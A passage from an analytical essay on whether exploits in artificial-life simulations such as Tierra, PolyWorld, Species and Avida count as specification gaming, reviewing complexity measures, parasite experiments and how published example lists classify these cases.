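That success also makes it hard to argue that the cannibals gamed reproduction, although a count of births would overstate their success, since some of the offspring were eaten. They may have disappointed Yaeger's hope for complex behaviour, but that hope was for the world as a whole rather than for any individual rule. Yaeger had not yet written a rule about the energy used in a birth, so the cannibals could not have followed the letter of one while defeating its purpose. On this evidence, they took advantage of an omission, and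 their behaviour would be gaming only if energy balance was already a requirement when they appeared.

### Suffocation in *Species*

The evidence is thinner for *Species: Artificial Life, Real Evolution*, a video game in which simulated creatures evolve. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, which quotes a development note from October 2018, the developer removed a strategy by which creatures "could gain energy by suffocating themselves". The quotation shows that the developer fixed an exploit, but not how suffocation produced energy or what the rule about breathing was supposed to do.

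Whether the creatures gamed a rule depends on those details. Two hypothetical mechanisms would fit the quotation. In the first, the formula for the energy that activity used up went negative when creatures ran out of air, so suffocating gave them energy. That would be a programming error. In the second, the developer gave suffocating creatures a little extra energy so that they could escape, and some creatures evolved to suffocate on purpose, which would be gaming a rule with a clear aim.

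The purpose of the game as a whole is better documented. In Revolutionary Games' *Devblog #5* (2016), the developer, who uses the name Quasar, calls *Species* an accurate simulation, stressing "accurate". He wrote this more than two years before the note about suffocation, so the exploit can't have prompted the description. A creature that gains energy by suffocating is not accurate. Unlike Tierra, *Species* was meant to imitate life on Earth, so its rules can fail to match something outside the game.

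Still, accuracy was a general aim that not every rule had to meet. In the same interview, Quasar says that creatures appear as fully formed juveniles and their physical abilities come from a combination of mathematics and "simply eyeballing the numbers". We therefore can't infer the purpose of the breathing rule from the purpose of the game.

The developer called the suffocating creatures' behavior "a survival strategy", so it did not defeat survival or reproduction, if those count as objectives. It did go against the hope for an accurate simulation. Whether the creatures gamed a particular rule is unknown.

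### Surprise and repair as evidence of purpose

We have a documented purpose for the slicer in Ray's Tierra but none for the breathing rule in *Species*. That makes Tierra's doubled block the stronger case of gaming, even though Ray left it alone. Many people would call the suffocating creatures in *Species* a clear example because the programmer had to remove their strategy, but a repair is not good evidence that a rule had a purpose.

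A repair shows that the designer disliked a result enough to change something, but not whether the designer had the relevant purpose from the start or adopted it after seeing the exploit. If Yaeger decided that parents should give up energy to produce offspring only after he had seen the cannibals, his repair introduced a new requirement that did not apply to the earlier versions. Designers also make changes for reasons unrelated to any rule's purpose, such as making a population more interesting to study, speeding up a simulation, or pleasing a game's players.

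The lack of a repair is just as ambiguous. Ray examined the organism with the doubled block after its run had ended, so a repair could no longer have protected the experiment. He may have thought the organism defeated the slicer and enjoyed it anyway.

Surprise is an even weaker guide to whether a rule has been gamed. Lehman and colleagues define it as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether these come from intuition, experience or theory. But what people expect to happen often differs from what they want to happen, and one of the categories in the collection consists of results that were better than the experimenters had expected. People can also foresee gaming. A government that installs speed cameras knows that some drivers will slow down only near the cameras, which defeats the purpose of the limit without surprising anyone.

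Relying on surprise or repair also makes the argument circular. We would say that an organism gamed a rule because it defeated the designer's purpose, and that we know the purpose because the organism's behaviour upset the designer. By that reasoning, every unwelcome result in an artificial world would be specification gaming, including ordinary bugs and failed experiments.

Evidence that would exist even if the exploit had never happened is safer to rely on. The design of Ofria's filter is one example. Another is Ray's explanation of size neutrality, which also applies to runs without the doubled block. For PolyWorld, such evidence may exist outside the published paper, because Yaeger says he kept snapshots of the code at various stages and journals for most of his simulations. If he wrote in a journal before the cannibals appeared that energy had to balance, that entry would be much better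 evidence of gaming than the repair is.

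## Measuring whether exploits defeated the hope for growing complexity

Ray wrote down his aims for Tierra as a whole, but we have no written purpose for PolyWorld's early energy rules. He published those aims together with his results, so they are not fully independent of what evolved. But he also said that the results fell far short of the aims, so he can hardly have chosen the aims to fit the results.

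### What Ray hoped for

Ray wanted to skip the early history of life by writing a self-copying program himself, and he called Tierra a first step towards growing diversity and complexity. He planned to add organised sexual reproduction and multicellular organisms before expecting anything like the Cambrian explosion. A plateau in the original Tierra is therefore less disappointing than the comparison with the Cambrian suggests.

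Ray also thought that complexity and diversity could drive their own growth, because organisms that exploit one another have to adapt to neighbours that are themselves evolving. On this theory, parasites help complexity grow. In his 1995 paper, Ray advises designers to let evolution find forms that "naturally exploit the possibilities inherent in the medium".

Some of Ray's other hopes had nothing to do with complexity. He thought evolution might become a method for optimising computer programs, and for that purpose the shrinking of programs to 22 instructions was a success. Whether the small programs defeated his purpose therefore depends on which purpose is meant.

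### When a hope can be gamed

Ray hoped that complexity would grow in Tierra, but no rule in its code counts species or measures complexity. Organisms therefore could not game his hope in the strict sense of complying with its wording while defeating its point, although complexity could still fail to grow.

The best case for saying that the exploits gamed the designer's hopes uses a looser sense of gaming. Ray relied on reproductive competition to produce complexity. Suppose an exploit spreads because it helps organisms reproduce, and the world ends up less complex than it would have been otherwise. Success at reproduction would then have reduced the complexity it was supposed to produce. This resembles the formal definitions of reward hacking, with whole worlds in place of policies.

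Testing for it requires two worlds that are identical except that the exploit is present in only one of them. Let H be the hoped-for property, such as the number of kinds of organism that coexist. The exploit games the hope, in the looser sense, if organisms that use it out-reproduce those that do not, and

H(with the exploit) < H(without the exploit)

The control matters because a world can stop producing anything new for many reasons. If complexity levels off at the same level in both worlds, the hope for growing complexity has failed, but the exploit did not cause the failure. Comparing a world only with its own past can't show whether the exploit was the cause.

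### Genome size and complexity in Tierra

Ray's longest runs used a size-neutral slicer and lasted up to 2.86 billion instructions. After the sudden growth to sizes of 400 to 800 instructions described earlier, one or two sizes would dominate a community for a long time, then a chaotic period would follow in which none did. Ray never saw a community move on to substantially larger sizes.

The number of sizes that coexisted seems to have levelled off much sooner. Ray says about a dozen more or less persistent sizes coexist by the end of the first 100 million instructions. New sizes kept appearing, and he counted 366 in a run of 526 million instructions and 1,180 in a run of 2.56 billion. But only 93 sizes in the shorter run and 367 in the longer one ever reached five individuals. The counts are also cumulative, so they would rise even if every new size replaced an old one.

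Genome length is a poor measure of complexity in any case, because a program can carry instructions that do nothing. Standish (2003), in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, used a measure that leaves such padding out. The idea is that a program is complex to the extent that you cannot change it without changing what it does. Let ℓ be a program's length and ω the number of programs of that length that behave in the same way. Tierra has 32 different instructions, so the program's complexity, in instructions, is

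C = ℓ − log₃₂ ω

If an 80-instruction program has 20 positions where any instruction would do, then 32²⁰ programs behave identically. The base-32 logarithm of that number is 20, so the program's complexity is 80 − 20 = 60. By the same reasoning, a string of junk has a complexity of zero, however long it is.

The difficult part is deciding which programs behave identically, because an organism's behaviour in Tierra depends on its neighbours. Standish took organisms from a long run, pitted them against one another in pairs, and grouped those that produced the same results into 26 types. He then estimated how many programs were equivalent to each type by examining programs up to two mutations away. This took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines.

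The run used a size-neutral slicer and lasted six billion instructions. The longest organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but Standish found no sign that complexity increased, and his table suggests that, if anything, it fell. The ancestor has a complexity score of about 70, and none of the other 25 types scores higher. The nine types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions score between 26 and 44, including one that is 397 instructions long and scores 34.

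So if Ray hoped that individual organisms would become more complex, that did not happen in this run. The evidence that exploits were responsible is weaker. The 45-instruction parasite scores about 37, roughly half the ancestor's score, so replacing hosts with parasites would lower the average. But Standish did not compare this run with one in which parasites could not arise. Also, with a size-neutral slicer, this parasite would not have copied itself faster than its host.

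The slicer is a more likely cause. In a later pilot study, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish tried slicer powers from 0.9 to 1 in steps of 0.01, running each for ten billion instructions. At 1, organisms grew until one filled more than half of the memory, leaving no room for its offspring, and the run ended. At 0.95 and 0.96, where short programs have a slight advantage, some organisms became more complex than the ancestor. The most complex organism had nearly twice the ancestor's complexity and appeared within the first 50 million instructions.

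The record-setting run also took its random numbers from unpredictable events in the computer's hardware. Standish reasoned that an ordinary random-number generator is a short program, so it can't supply a world with unlimited new information. The effect of this change was too small to be statistically convincing.

Complexity did not grow without limit in any of these runs, and there were too few runs to be sure of the best setting. But they show that organisms in Tierra can become considerably more complex than the ancestor if the experimenter adjusts one number, without first removing the parasites.

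Standish also questions whether the complexity of individual organisms is the right thing to measure. He points out that there is little clear evidence that organisms on Earth have become more complex since the Cambrian, while the diversity of life has grown enormously. He recommends measuring the complexity of Tierra's whole ecosystem, but says there is no good theory of how to do it. An ecosystem measure fits Ray's hope better, because he wanted diversity as well as complexity and expected both to come from interactions.

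### Measuring whether innovations last

Another approach measures whether evolution keeps producing innovations that survive, without examining what they do. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) give each genotype a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the genotype exists. Diversity is the number of genotypes present, and mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by that number. If a world contains three genotypes that have existed for 10, 20 and 60 steps, its diversity is 3 and its mean activity is 30. A third statistic, new activity, covers genotypes that have only just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful.

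Some genotypes last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues compare each run with a "neutral shadow". In the shadow, births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the real run, but chance decides which organism reproduces and which one dies. Being well adapted cannot help a genotype last in the shadow, so if a genotype in the real run lasts much longer than genotypes usually do in the shadow, that is evidence of adaptation.

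Bedau and colleagues sort worlds into three classes. In class 1, there is no more activity than in the shadow. New adaptations keep arriving in classes 2 and 3, but diversity stays within a limit in class 2 and grows without limit in class 3. Diversity counts as growing without limit only if the highest diversity reached so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero. A world whose diversity grew forever in proportion to the square root of time would therefore count as limited.

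They applied these statistics to the fossil record and to Echo, John Holland's simulated world in which agents gather resources, fight, trade and mate. One fossil data set covered 7,111 families of organisms, and another covered 3,358 families of marine animals. The fossil record fell in class 3. Echo fell in class 1 or class 2 under every setting they tried, and they suspected that no existing artificial world was in class 3. Recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth of diversity on Earth and makes the comparison slightly unfair to Echo.

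Bedau and colleagues' results from Echo bear on exploitation, though they did not classify Tierra in this paper. When agents rarely interacted and lost few resources to a "metabolic tax", they showed no more activity than the shadow. Adaptive activity appeared when the probability of interacting was at least 0.5 and the tax was between 0.15 and 0.4. In Echo, an agent that wins a fight can kill the loser and take its resources. If such exploitation stifled innovation, we would expect less activity with more interaction. The results only hint that it did not, since the two settings changed together and the interactions also included trade and mating.

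In *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, Taylor (1999) applied similar statistics, again with a neutral shadow, to Cosmos, a relative of Tierra with a population of several thousand self-copying programs. Taylor repeated runs with different random seeds to see how much the results depended on chance. Other experiments varied the mutation rate, the sharing of processor time, the supply of energy and the ability to read a neighbour's code. From these results and earlier work, Taylor concluded that models like Cosmos and Tierra lacked an adequate theory of what open-ended evolution requires, especially of the necessary environments and interactions.

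By that diagnosis, the fault lies in the design of the world, not in the exploits of its organisms. In *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor similarly argues that parasites appeared in Tierra because Ray's design, and the way he wrote the ancestor, made them very easy for evolution to discover. Most innovations in such worlds are "more-of-the-same", such as better optimised code, and none is comparable to the evolution of flight or a new sense.

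Taylor calls innovations of that deeper kind creative, and says that a world can be open-ended without being creative if new and successful organisms keep appearing. By this standard, Tierra might count as open-ended, at least for a while. Ray reports communities "exhibiting open-ended evolution by natural selection", but Standish says that researchers have long recognised that Tierra is not open-ended. They probably disagree more about how much novelty the term requires than about what happened in Tierra.

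### Communities with and without parasites

Ray's experiment with twenty sizes of host, described earlier, has the control that the long runs lack, because he ran the same community with and without the 45-instruction parasite. The slicer favoured small programs in both cases. If the measure is the number of host sizes left at the end, it was 8 without the parasite and 15 with it, whereas gaming should have lowered the number.

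Ray compared the parasite to a keystone species, one whose presence allows many others to survive. But he reports only one pair of communities. He had also switched mutation off, so the experiment shows that a parasite can preserve the diversity Ray supplied, but not that it can create more, and it provides no evidence about complexity.

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) measured complexity using the parasites that Zaman had added to Avida. A host had to perform at least one of nine logical functions to obtain the resource it needed to reproduce, and hard functions yielded no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function.

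Avida's organisms can build all nine functions from a single operation, NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The minimum number of NANDs a function needs is a simple measure of its complexity, ranging from one for functions such as NOT to five for EQU, which checks whether two inputs are equal. Even the shortest program for EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

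Zaman and colleagues evolved 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, all starting from hosts that could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Complexity also rose slowly without parasites, which Zaman and colleagues explain as a random walk with a lower limit: a host simpler than the starting one could not reproduce, so complexity could not fall below its starting level.

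Hosts with parasites were under pressure to keep evolving, because a host can escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites can't perform. Many parasites could perform four or five functions at once, so switching between easy functions soon stopped working and the hosts had to evolve harder ones. If the parasites had lost their old abilities whenever they gained new ones, the hosts could have kept escaping by alternating between two easy functions.

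Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by interfering with the parasites in several ways:

- When they removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that still had parasites, but more complex than those that never had any.
- When they froze the mixture of parasites as it stood at the halfway point, or replayed a recording of how it had changed in an earlier run, the hosts again reached an intermediate level.
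- When they kept only one resistant host and one matching parasite in each round, so that no varied population of parasites could cover the old functions, the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

When H is measured also matters. In another experiment, the hosts started out performing EQU. Those with parasites rapidly became simpler because they escaped by switching to easier functions, but their complexity then levelled off above that of hosts without parasites. Someone who looked only at the early results might have concluded that parasites simplify their hosts.

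The controls are good, but Tierra's parasites may not have the same effect. Zaman and colleagues tied infection to the functions that a host performs, so a host that keeps escaping infection eventually has to perform a harder function. Resistance in Tierra did not need a longer program. The hosts that resisted the 45-instruction parasite had 79 instructions, one fewer than the ancestor. The scale in Avida also stops at five, so we can't tell from the experiment whether complexity would have kept growing.

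### Complexity under designed rewards

EQU has also evolved in Avida without parasites. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave organisms extra processor time for performing logical functions. When they rewarded all nine functions, with larger bonuses for harder ones, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did. Complex functions evolved by building on simpler ones, which selection preserved only if they were also useful. No particular intermediate step was essential.

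| Experiment | What the experimenters rewarded | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | All nine functions, harder ones more | No | 23 of 50 |
| Lenski and colleagues | EQU only | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | All nine functions equally | Yes | 17 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | All nine functions equally | No | 0 of 50 |

The two experiments differed in other settings, so the 23 and the 17 are not directly comparable. The comparison within each experiment is sound, though, and the results are very similar. Parasites had roughly the same effect as a carefully graded set of rewards, which supports Ray's theory that organisms can give one another the challenges that a designer would otherwise have to write.

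The populations rewarded only for EQU also show that a designer can be disappointed without any gaming, even when there is a written reward. The rule in that experiment rewarded exactly what the designers were looking for, but mutation never produced the code needed to earn the reward or get around it. An organism would have gamed the rule if it had collected the bonus without comparing its inputs, perhaps by producing the right output by chance.

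### Parasites that can destroy their world

Parasites arise by themselves in Stringmol, a world of short programs that copy their neighbours instead of themselves. A parasite gets its neighbours to copy it but cannot copy them in return. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, set no task or measure of fitness and started each run with a handwritten program that copies others. Parasites appeared almost immediately, and because they did not need any copying code, they could be very short and quick to copy.

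In earlier versions of Stringmol, any program could meet any other, and populations quickly died out. Hickinbotham and colleagues later placed the programs on a grid, where each one could react only with its immediate neighbours, so that a group of copiers could survive at a distance from the parasites. Of 20 runs, twelve died out and eight survived past two million time steps. They attribute the early extinctions to fast-copying parasites.

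The survivors evolved elaborate defences. In the run described in most detail, the copiers first evolved to rewrite their own code before copying a neighbour. This added the same delay to every copy, which reduced the parasites' advantage from being short. Copiers then evolved to hand control to the neighbour partway through, and to copy it only if it contained the code to hand control back. Parasites acquired that code too, and the copiers evolved two more checks. At one point, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic, or about 6%.

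Once parasites were rare, the defences hindered the copiers more than they helped. The copiers became simpler, and new parasites arose. This compares a world with its own past, so it is weaker evidence than Zaman's controls, but it supports the same conclusion, that complexity stayed high only while there was something to defend against.

The extinct runs come closest to showing exploits defeating a designer's hope. The parasites were copied so successfully that nothing was left to copy them, and a dead world has no complexity. Whether the exploit lowered H overall depends on how we count those runs. Suppose, for simplicity, that without parasites every run would have survived and kept the original program's complexity, set at 1. With parasites, 40% of the runs survived, so the survivors would need an average complexity of 2.5 to bring the average across all runs back to 1. A designer who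 wanted most runs to flourish might be disappointed by the parasites, but one who needed only a single remarkable run would be glad to have them.

### Replicators from random programs

Ray and Hickinbotham both began with a program that someone had written to make copies, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with a soup of random programs. The researchers repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again. Programs could overwrite themselves and each other. Self-replicators tended to arise and take over, even when the researchers added no random mutations. In one very simple programming language, replicators were possible but had not arisen.

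This makes it harder to treat reproduction as a specification. Ray at least chose to put a self-copying program into Tierra, whereas here nobody wrote a replicator or rewarded copying. Yet once a replicator existed, it spread for the same reason that fast copiers spread in Tierra.

In the soup, copying can also raise the measured complexity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate how much information each byte would contain if only the frequencies of the different bytes mattered, then subtract the compressed size per byte. A random soup scores about zero because compression can't shrink it. A soup made entirely of copies of one 64-byte program, in which no byte value appears twice, would score nearly six, because the frequencies give six bits per byte but the soup compresses to almost nothing.

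The score is useful for detecting when replicators take over. It would be a misleading measure of what Ray wanted, because a single program that wiped out all the others would raise it. If we used this score as H, an exploit that destroyed diversity could look like progress toward what Ray hoped for.

### Current definitions of open-endedness

Researchers still disagree about what such measures should capture. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes three views of open-endedness. In one, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel to and learnable by an observer. Another emphasises diversity and gradually increasing complexity. The third describes open-endedness as a continuing search through a vast space without an explicit final goal.

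The 397-instruction organism from Standish's run shows why the choice matters. Its exact sequence of instructions had almost certainly never existed before, so it was novel, but it was mostly junk, which contains no pattern to learn. The paper excludes television static from open-endedness for the same reason. Tierra fares best under the third view, since it had no explicit goal, though its searches often settled on programs of a fixed size. Ray's wording is closest to the second view.

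*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of ecologies of language-model agents, defines open-ended evolution as producing new and increasingly complex outcomes without settling into equilibrium. That definition would exclude Ray's optimisation runs. His host-parasite communities are harder to classify because a population that cycles does not settle into equilibrium but may not produce anything new.

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Tierra's plateaus are therefore not unusual, and attributing them to its parasites would be a mistake without checking whether comparable parasite-free worlds also plateau.

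In June 2026, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) said that there was still no rigorous definition of open-endedness, which makes it risky to compare one world's score with another's. Such comparisons also face a practical obstacle, since some of the statistics in MODES, a set of tools for measuring open-ended evolution, make sense only in Avida, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Comparing two versions of the same world, one with an exploit and one without, avoids much of this difficulty because the measure only has to mean the same thing in both. In Tierra, an experimenter could create the version without the exploit by preventing organisms from executing their neighbours' code.

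## Deciding whether a case belongs on a list of specification-gaming examples

Someone compiling a list of examples usually has to decide from a paragraph or two whether a case counts as specification gaming. They can't, for instance, rerun Tierra without its parasites. Three compilations cover cases from artificial life, and they differ on whether several of them count.

### Where the compilers put each case

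Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and found that they fell roughly into four groups:

- "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where experimenters asked evolution for something other than what they thought they were asking for. (An earlier version of the paper called this group "selection gone wild".)
- "Unintended debugging" covers exploits of unknown bugs in software or hardware.
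- "Exceeding expectations" covers legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters thought evolution would produce.
- "Convergence with biology" covers results that resemble something in nature, despite the differences between computers and living things.

They put Ofria's filter in Avida under misspecified fitness functions and Tierra's parasites under convergence with biology.

Stuart Armstrong summarised the paper in a 2018 post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*. The post lists six kinds of behaviour, including parasitism in Tierra.

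The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains a list of specification-gaming examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy saved in 2024, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. A second, unofficial copy has entries from as late as 2023 and is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, which is the name of a different problem. Neither copy has an entry for Tierra. The list accepts submissions through an online form, so later versions may differ.

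| Case | Lehman and colleagues | *The many ways AIs behave badly* | *Specification Gaming Examples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's parasites | Convergence with biology | Yes | No |
| Ofria's filter in Avida | Misspecified fitness functions | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that walked on its elbows | Exceeding expectations | Yes | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Exceeding expectations | No | Yes |
| PolyWorld's cannibals | No | No | Yes |
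| Suffocation in *Species* | No | No | Yes |

Researchers wanted the fastest gait for a six-legged robot at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that no gait was possible with all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two tones apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it depended on components that were not connected to the main circuit.

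None of the three compilations includes the organism in Tierra that claimed twice the memory it needed.

A case's category in the first column of the table doesn't determine whether it is gaming. "Convergence with biology" describes what a result looks like, and "misspecified fitness functions" describes how a result relates to the experimenter's aims, so a case could belong in both. The "bloat" described by Lehman and colleagues is one such case. Programs evolved under a written score kept growing until they were mostly junk code, which could be deleted without changing what the programs did. Mutations were less likely to hit working code in programs with more junk, so those programs had more offspring that worked as well as they did. The growth used up computing time and made improvements rarer. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution had an "agenda" distinct from the programmer's, but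 they put this case under convergence with biology, next to Tierra's parasites.

The paper's discussion section gives slightly better evidence of how the parasites were viewed. It connects the cases of "selection gone wild" with reward hacking but does not extend the comparison to the cases of convergence. Still, nothing in the paper suggests that anyone considered whether the parasites were gaming something and decided they were not.

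Armstrong's inclusion of Tierra is weak evidence in the other direction, because the post lists striking behaviour, only some of which is gaming. Armstrong writes "(mis)behave" and includes the robot that walked on its elbows, which did what the researchers had asked.

### What Krakovna's list is supposed to contain

Krakovna's list has an explicit test for inclusion. In the introduction, which *Goal Misgeneralisation* reproduces, Krakovna starts from the usual definition of specification gaming, concedes that the category is somewhat vague, and says it covers behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Krakovna also screens out submissions that are merely surprising.

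The list excludes suboptimal solutions, which disappoint the designer without satisfying the specification. For example, the Avida populations that could earn rewards only for EQU never evolved it. The list also excludes solutions that are merely surprising, since these may satisfy both the specification and the designer, like the robot that walked on its elbows.

The test seems to have worked well on the paper by Lehman and colleagues. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists that paper as the place where the compiler found 14 of its cases. Seven are from the paper's group on misspecified fitness functions, seven are from its group on unintended debugging, and none are from its other two groups. Whoever drew on the paper had presumably read about the parasites too, so their absence from the list is probably not an oversight, though perhaps nobody proposed them.

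Thompson's circuit was added to the list in a different way, and its inclusion is harder to defend. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart and got one. The unofficial copy adds columns for each entry's "intended goal" and "misspecified goal", and it lists the intended goal as designing "a connected digital circuit" for the task. Lehman and colleagues report only that Thompson assumed the disconnected parts had no effect. Assuming that a circuit will work a certain way is different from requiring it to, and the word "connected" may have come from whoever filled in the column.

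The entries from artificial life have the same weakness, to different degrees. For Ofria's filter, the intended goal is to eliminate mutations that increased replication rates, and the misspecified goal is to measure each mutant and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. These descriptions match Ofria's aim and what he did. For PolyWorld's cannibals, the intended goal is to "survive and reproduce, in a biologically plausible manner". Yaeger did want lifelike behaviour from his world, but the entry presents this as an instruction to each organism. It is also unclear whether the cannibals broke that instruction, since many real animals eat their young. Creating a newborn's energy from nothing is biologically implausible, but that was a feature of Yaeger's program, not of the cannibals' behaviour.

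The entry for *Species* has the same intended goal but describes PolyWorld's exploit, in which sedentary creatures eat their children. Someone evidently copied the text into the wrong row, and the row omits the *Species* exploit, in which suffocation gave the creatures energy. Anyone citing an entry should check the original source first.

### What the list is for

Whether a doubtful case belongs on the list depends partly on what people do with it. Krakovna has described two uses.

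One purpose of a list of examples is to persuade. People who hear a single example of specification gaming tend to answer that the designer could just have closed the loophole. That answer is less convincing after fifty examples, each with a different loophole that looks obvious only in hindsight. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that their list shows how big the problem is and how many ways an agent can game an objective.

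Doubtful cases add very little to this argument. Without PolyWorld and *Species*, the 2024 copy of the list would still have 60 entries, and two more won't persuade anyone who is unmoved by those. But a sceptic who looks up one entry and finds that the designer never asked for anything has a reason to distrust the others. A list meant to persuade should therefore leave out doubtful cases.

The other use is research, especially sorting failures into kinds that need different remedies. Krakovna used the examples to separate badly designed rewards from badly implemented ones. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) later distinguished goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over as its designers wanted. This can happen even if the reward was right, so a better reward would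 not necessarily prevent it.

Tierra's parasites fit neither description, because they had no reward that someone could have designed better and did not learn a goal in one setting and take it to another. Adding them to a list of specification-gaming examples would obscure what the other entries share, which is a difference between what was specified and what was intended.

### Category errors, mistakes and borderline cases

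A stronger objection is that calling the parasites specification gaming is a category error, an idea Gilbert Ryle popularised in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks of the university as one more building, when it is the way everything they have seen is organised.

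Mistaking a library for a college is an ordinary error, because a library is the sort of thing that could have been a college. In a borderline case, such as an institution that houses and teaches students but lacks some of a college's legal powers, two people may know everything about the institution and still disagree about whether to call it a college.

All three problems arise with lists of specification-gaming examples. Calling the robot on its elbows an example would be an ordinary mistake, because the robot had an objective it could have gamed but did what the researchers wanted. Borderline cases arise because, as Krakovna and colleagues put it, unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective way to divide it. The robot arm that flipped its block is at one end, and Move 37 is at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played that move against Lee Sedol, and it surprised human experts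 but helped to win the game.

In Tierra, fast copiers take over because of how the slicer, the reaper and the mutations work together. Someone who reads the code for these rules, asks where the objective is, and decides it must be "reproduce as fast as possible" is mistaking a result of the rules for a further rule or instruction. This is much like the category error of Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and then asks where the university is. Studying the parasite more closely would not correct the error, because the error is about what counts as an objective.

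The category-error objection has limits, because people can set up a whole process to get a particular result, just as they can found a university on purpose. Mills and colleagues did this when they demanded that their RNA multiply as fast as possible. A researcher can therefore want the overall effect of a set of rules, and documents may support or refute the claim that a particular researcher did. The effect alone is not enough to infer that the researcher asked for it.

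PolyWorld illustrates a fourth problem, which is missing evidence about what Yaeger required when the cannibals appeared. Calling this a borderline case suggests that the answer is a matter of choice, but an old journal entry might settle the question.

### Arguments for and against listing exploits without a score

The main argument against listing such exploits is that doing so treats the physics of a simulated world as part of a goal someone specified. In the unofficial copy, the misspecified goal for PolyWorld is to survive and reproduce in a simulation where living uses energy and giving birth does not. "Survive and reproduce" sounds like a goal, but the rest describes how the simulation worked. By the same method, cuckoos would belong on the list, with the misspecified goal of surviving and reproducing in a wood where other birds will feed their chicks.

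We could just as easily write an entry for the 45-instruction parasite, but we would have to add a condition that Ray did not supply. The entry would give the misspecified goal as reproducing in a memory where organisms may run one another's code, and the intended goal as reproducing with one's own code. The parasite would look like a textbook example only because we added "with one's own code", since the two goals are the same without those words.

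The argument for listing these cases is that designers can get unplanned results from selection even without a score. Ray, Yaeger and Ofria all got such results, and only Ofria used anything like a score. If the list contained only bad scores, readers might conclude that avoiding scores avoids the problem. Experimenters need to know that it doesn't. In Tierra, parasites kept evolution going after Ray had switched mutation off to stop it, and that could ruin an experiment whether or not anyone calls it gaming.

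Krakovna and colleagues give this argument some support. They trace many misspecified tasks to assumptions that designers never stated, often about details that "simply never occurred to the designer". A designer can make such assumptions when designing a world as easily as when designing a reward.

That is a good reason to publish these cases, but not to publish them as specification gaming. The 2024 copy of the list already links to a separate list for goal misgeneralisation. Someone could start another for unplanned selection, meaning selection that a designer set up without foreseeing what it would favour. Tierra's parasites would be an obvious first entry, and nobody would have to invent an intended goal for them. However, fewer people may read a second list. A single list with a column for the kind of failure would avoid this, provided that compilers could leave the "intended goal"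 column empty.

The designer's reaction should not decide whether a case belongs on the list. Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone testing a learning algorithm can welcome specification gaming, because it shows that the algorithm found a new way to do what it was told. The same behaviour is a problem for someone who needs a stack of blocks. Ray was amused by the organism that claimed twice its size, but that is a tester's reaction and doesn't settle whether the organism gamed the slicer.

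### Five questions for a compiler

Someone compiling the list can decide most cases by answering five questions in order and stopping at the first "no" or "unknown". If more than one rule might have been gamed, they need to answer the questions separately for each rule.

1. **Which rule or score might the organism have gamed, and who wrote it?** The evidence is the code and settings of the run in question, or a requirement that the designer wrote down beforehand. The rule has to be one that applies to organisms, as opposed to part of an organism's own program.

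2. **What did its author want it to do?** The evidence should be something that would exist even if the exploit had never happened, such as design notes, an account of other runs or the form of the rule itself. If the only evidence is that the designer was surprised or made a repair, the answer is "unknown".

3. **Did the organism comply with the rule as written?** This needs a listing of the organism's program or a record of what it did. If it succeeded because of a programming error, the entry should say so, because fixing an error and rewriting a badly chosen rule are different jobs.

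4. **Did the rule fail in its purpose as a result?** A measurement or calculation should compare what happened with what would have happened without the exploit.

5. **Did the organism gain from that failure?** The evidence is its rate of reproduction with and without the exploit.

A case belongs on the list if all five questions get a "yes", or a definite answer where one is asked for. If the compiler can't name a rule, or the rule's author had no purpose for it, there was nothing to game. A "no" to a later question means there was something to game but the organism didn't game it. If the compiler reaches an "unknown", the case should wait, with a note of what evidence would settle it.

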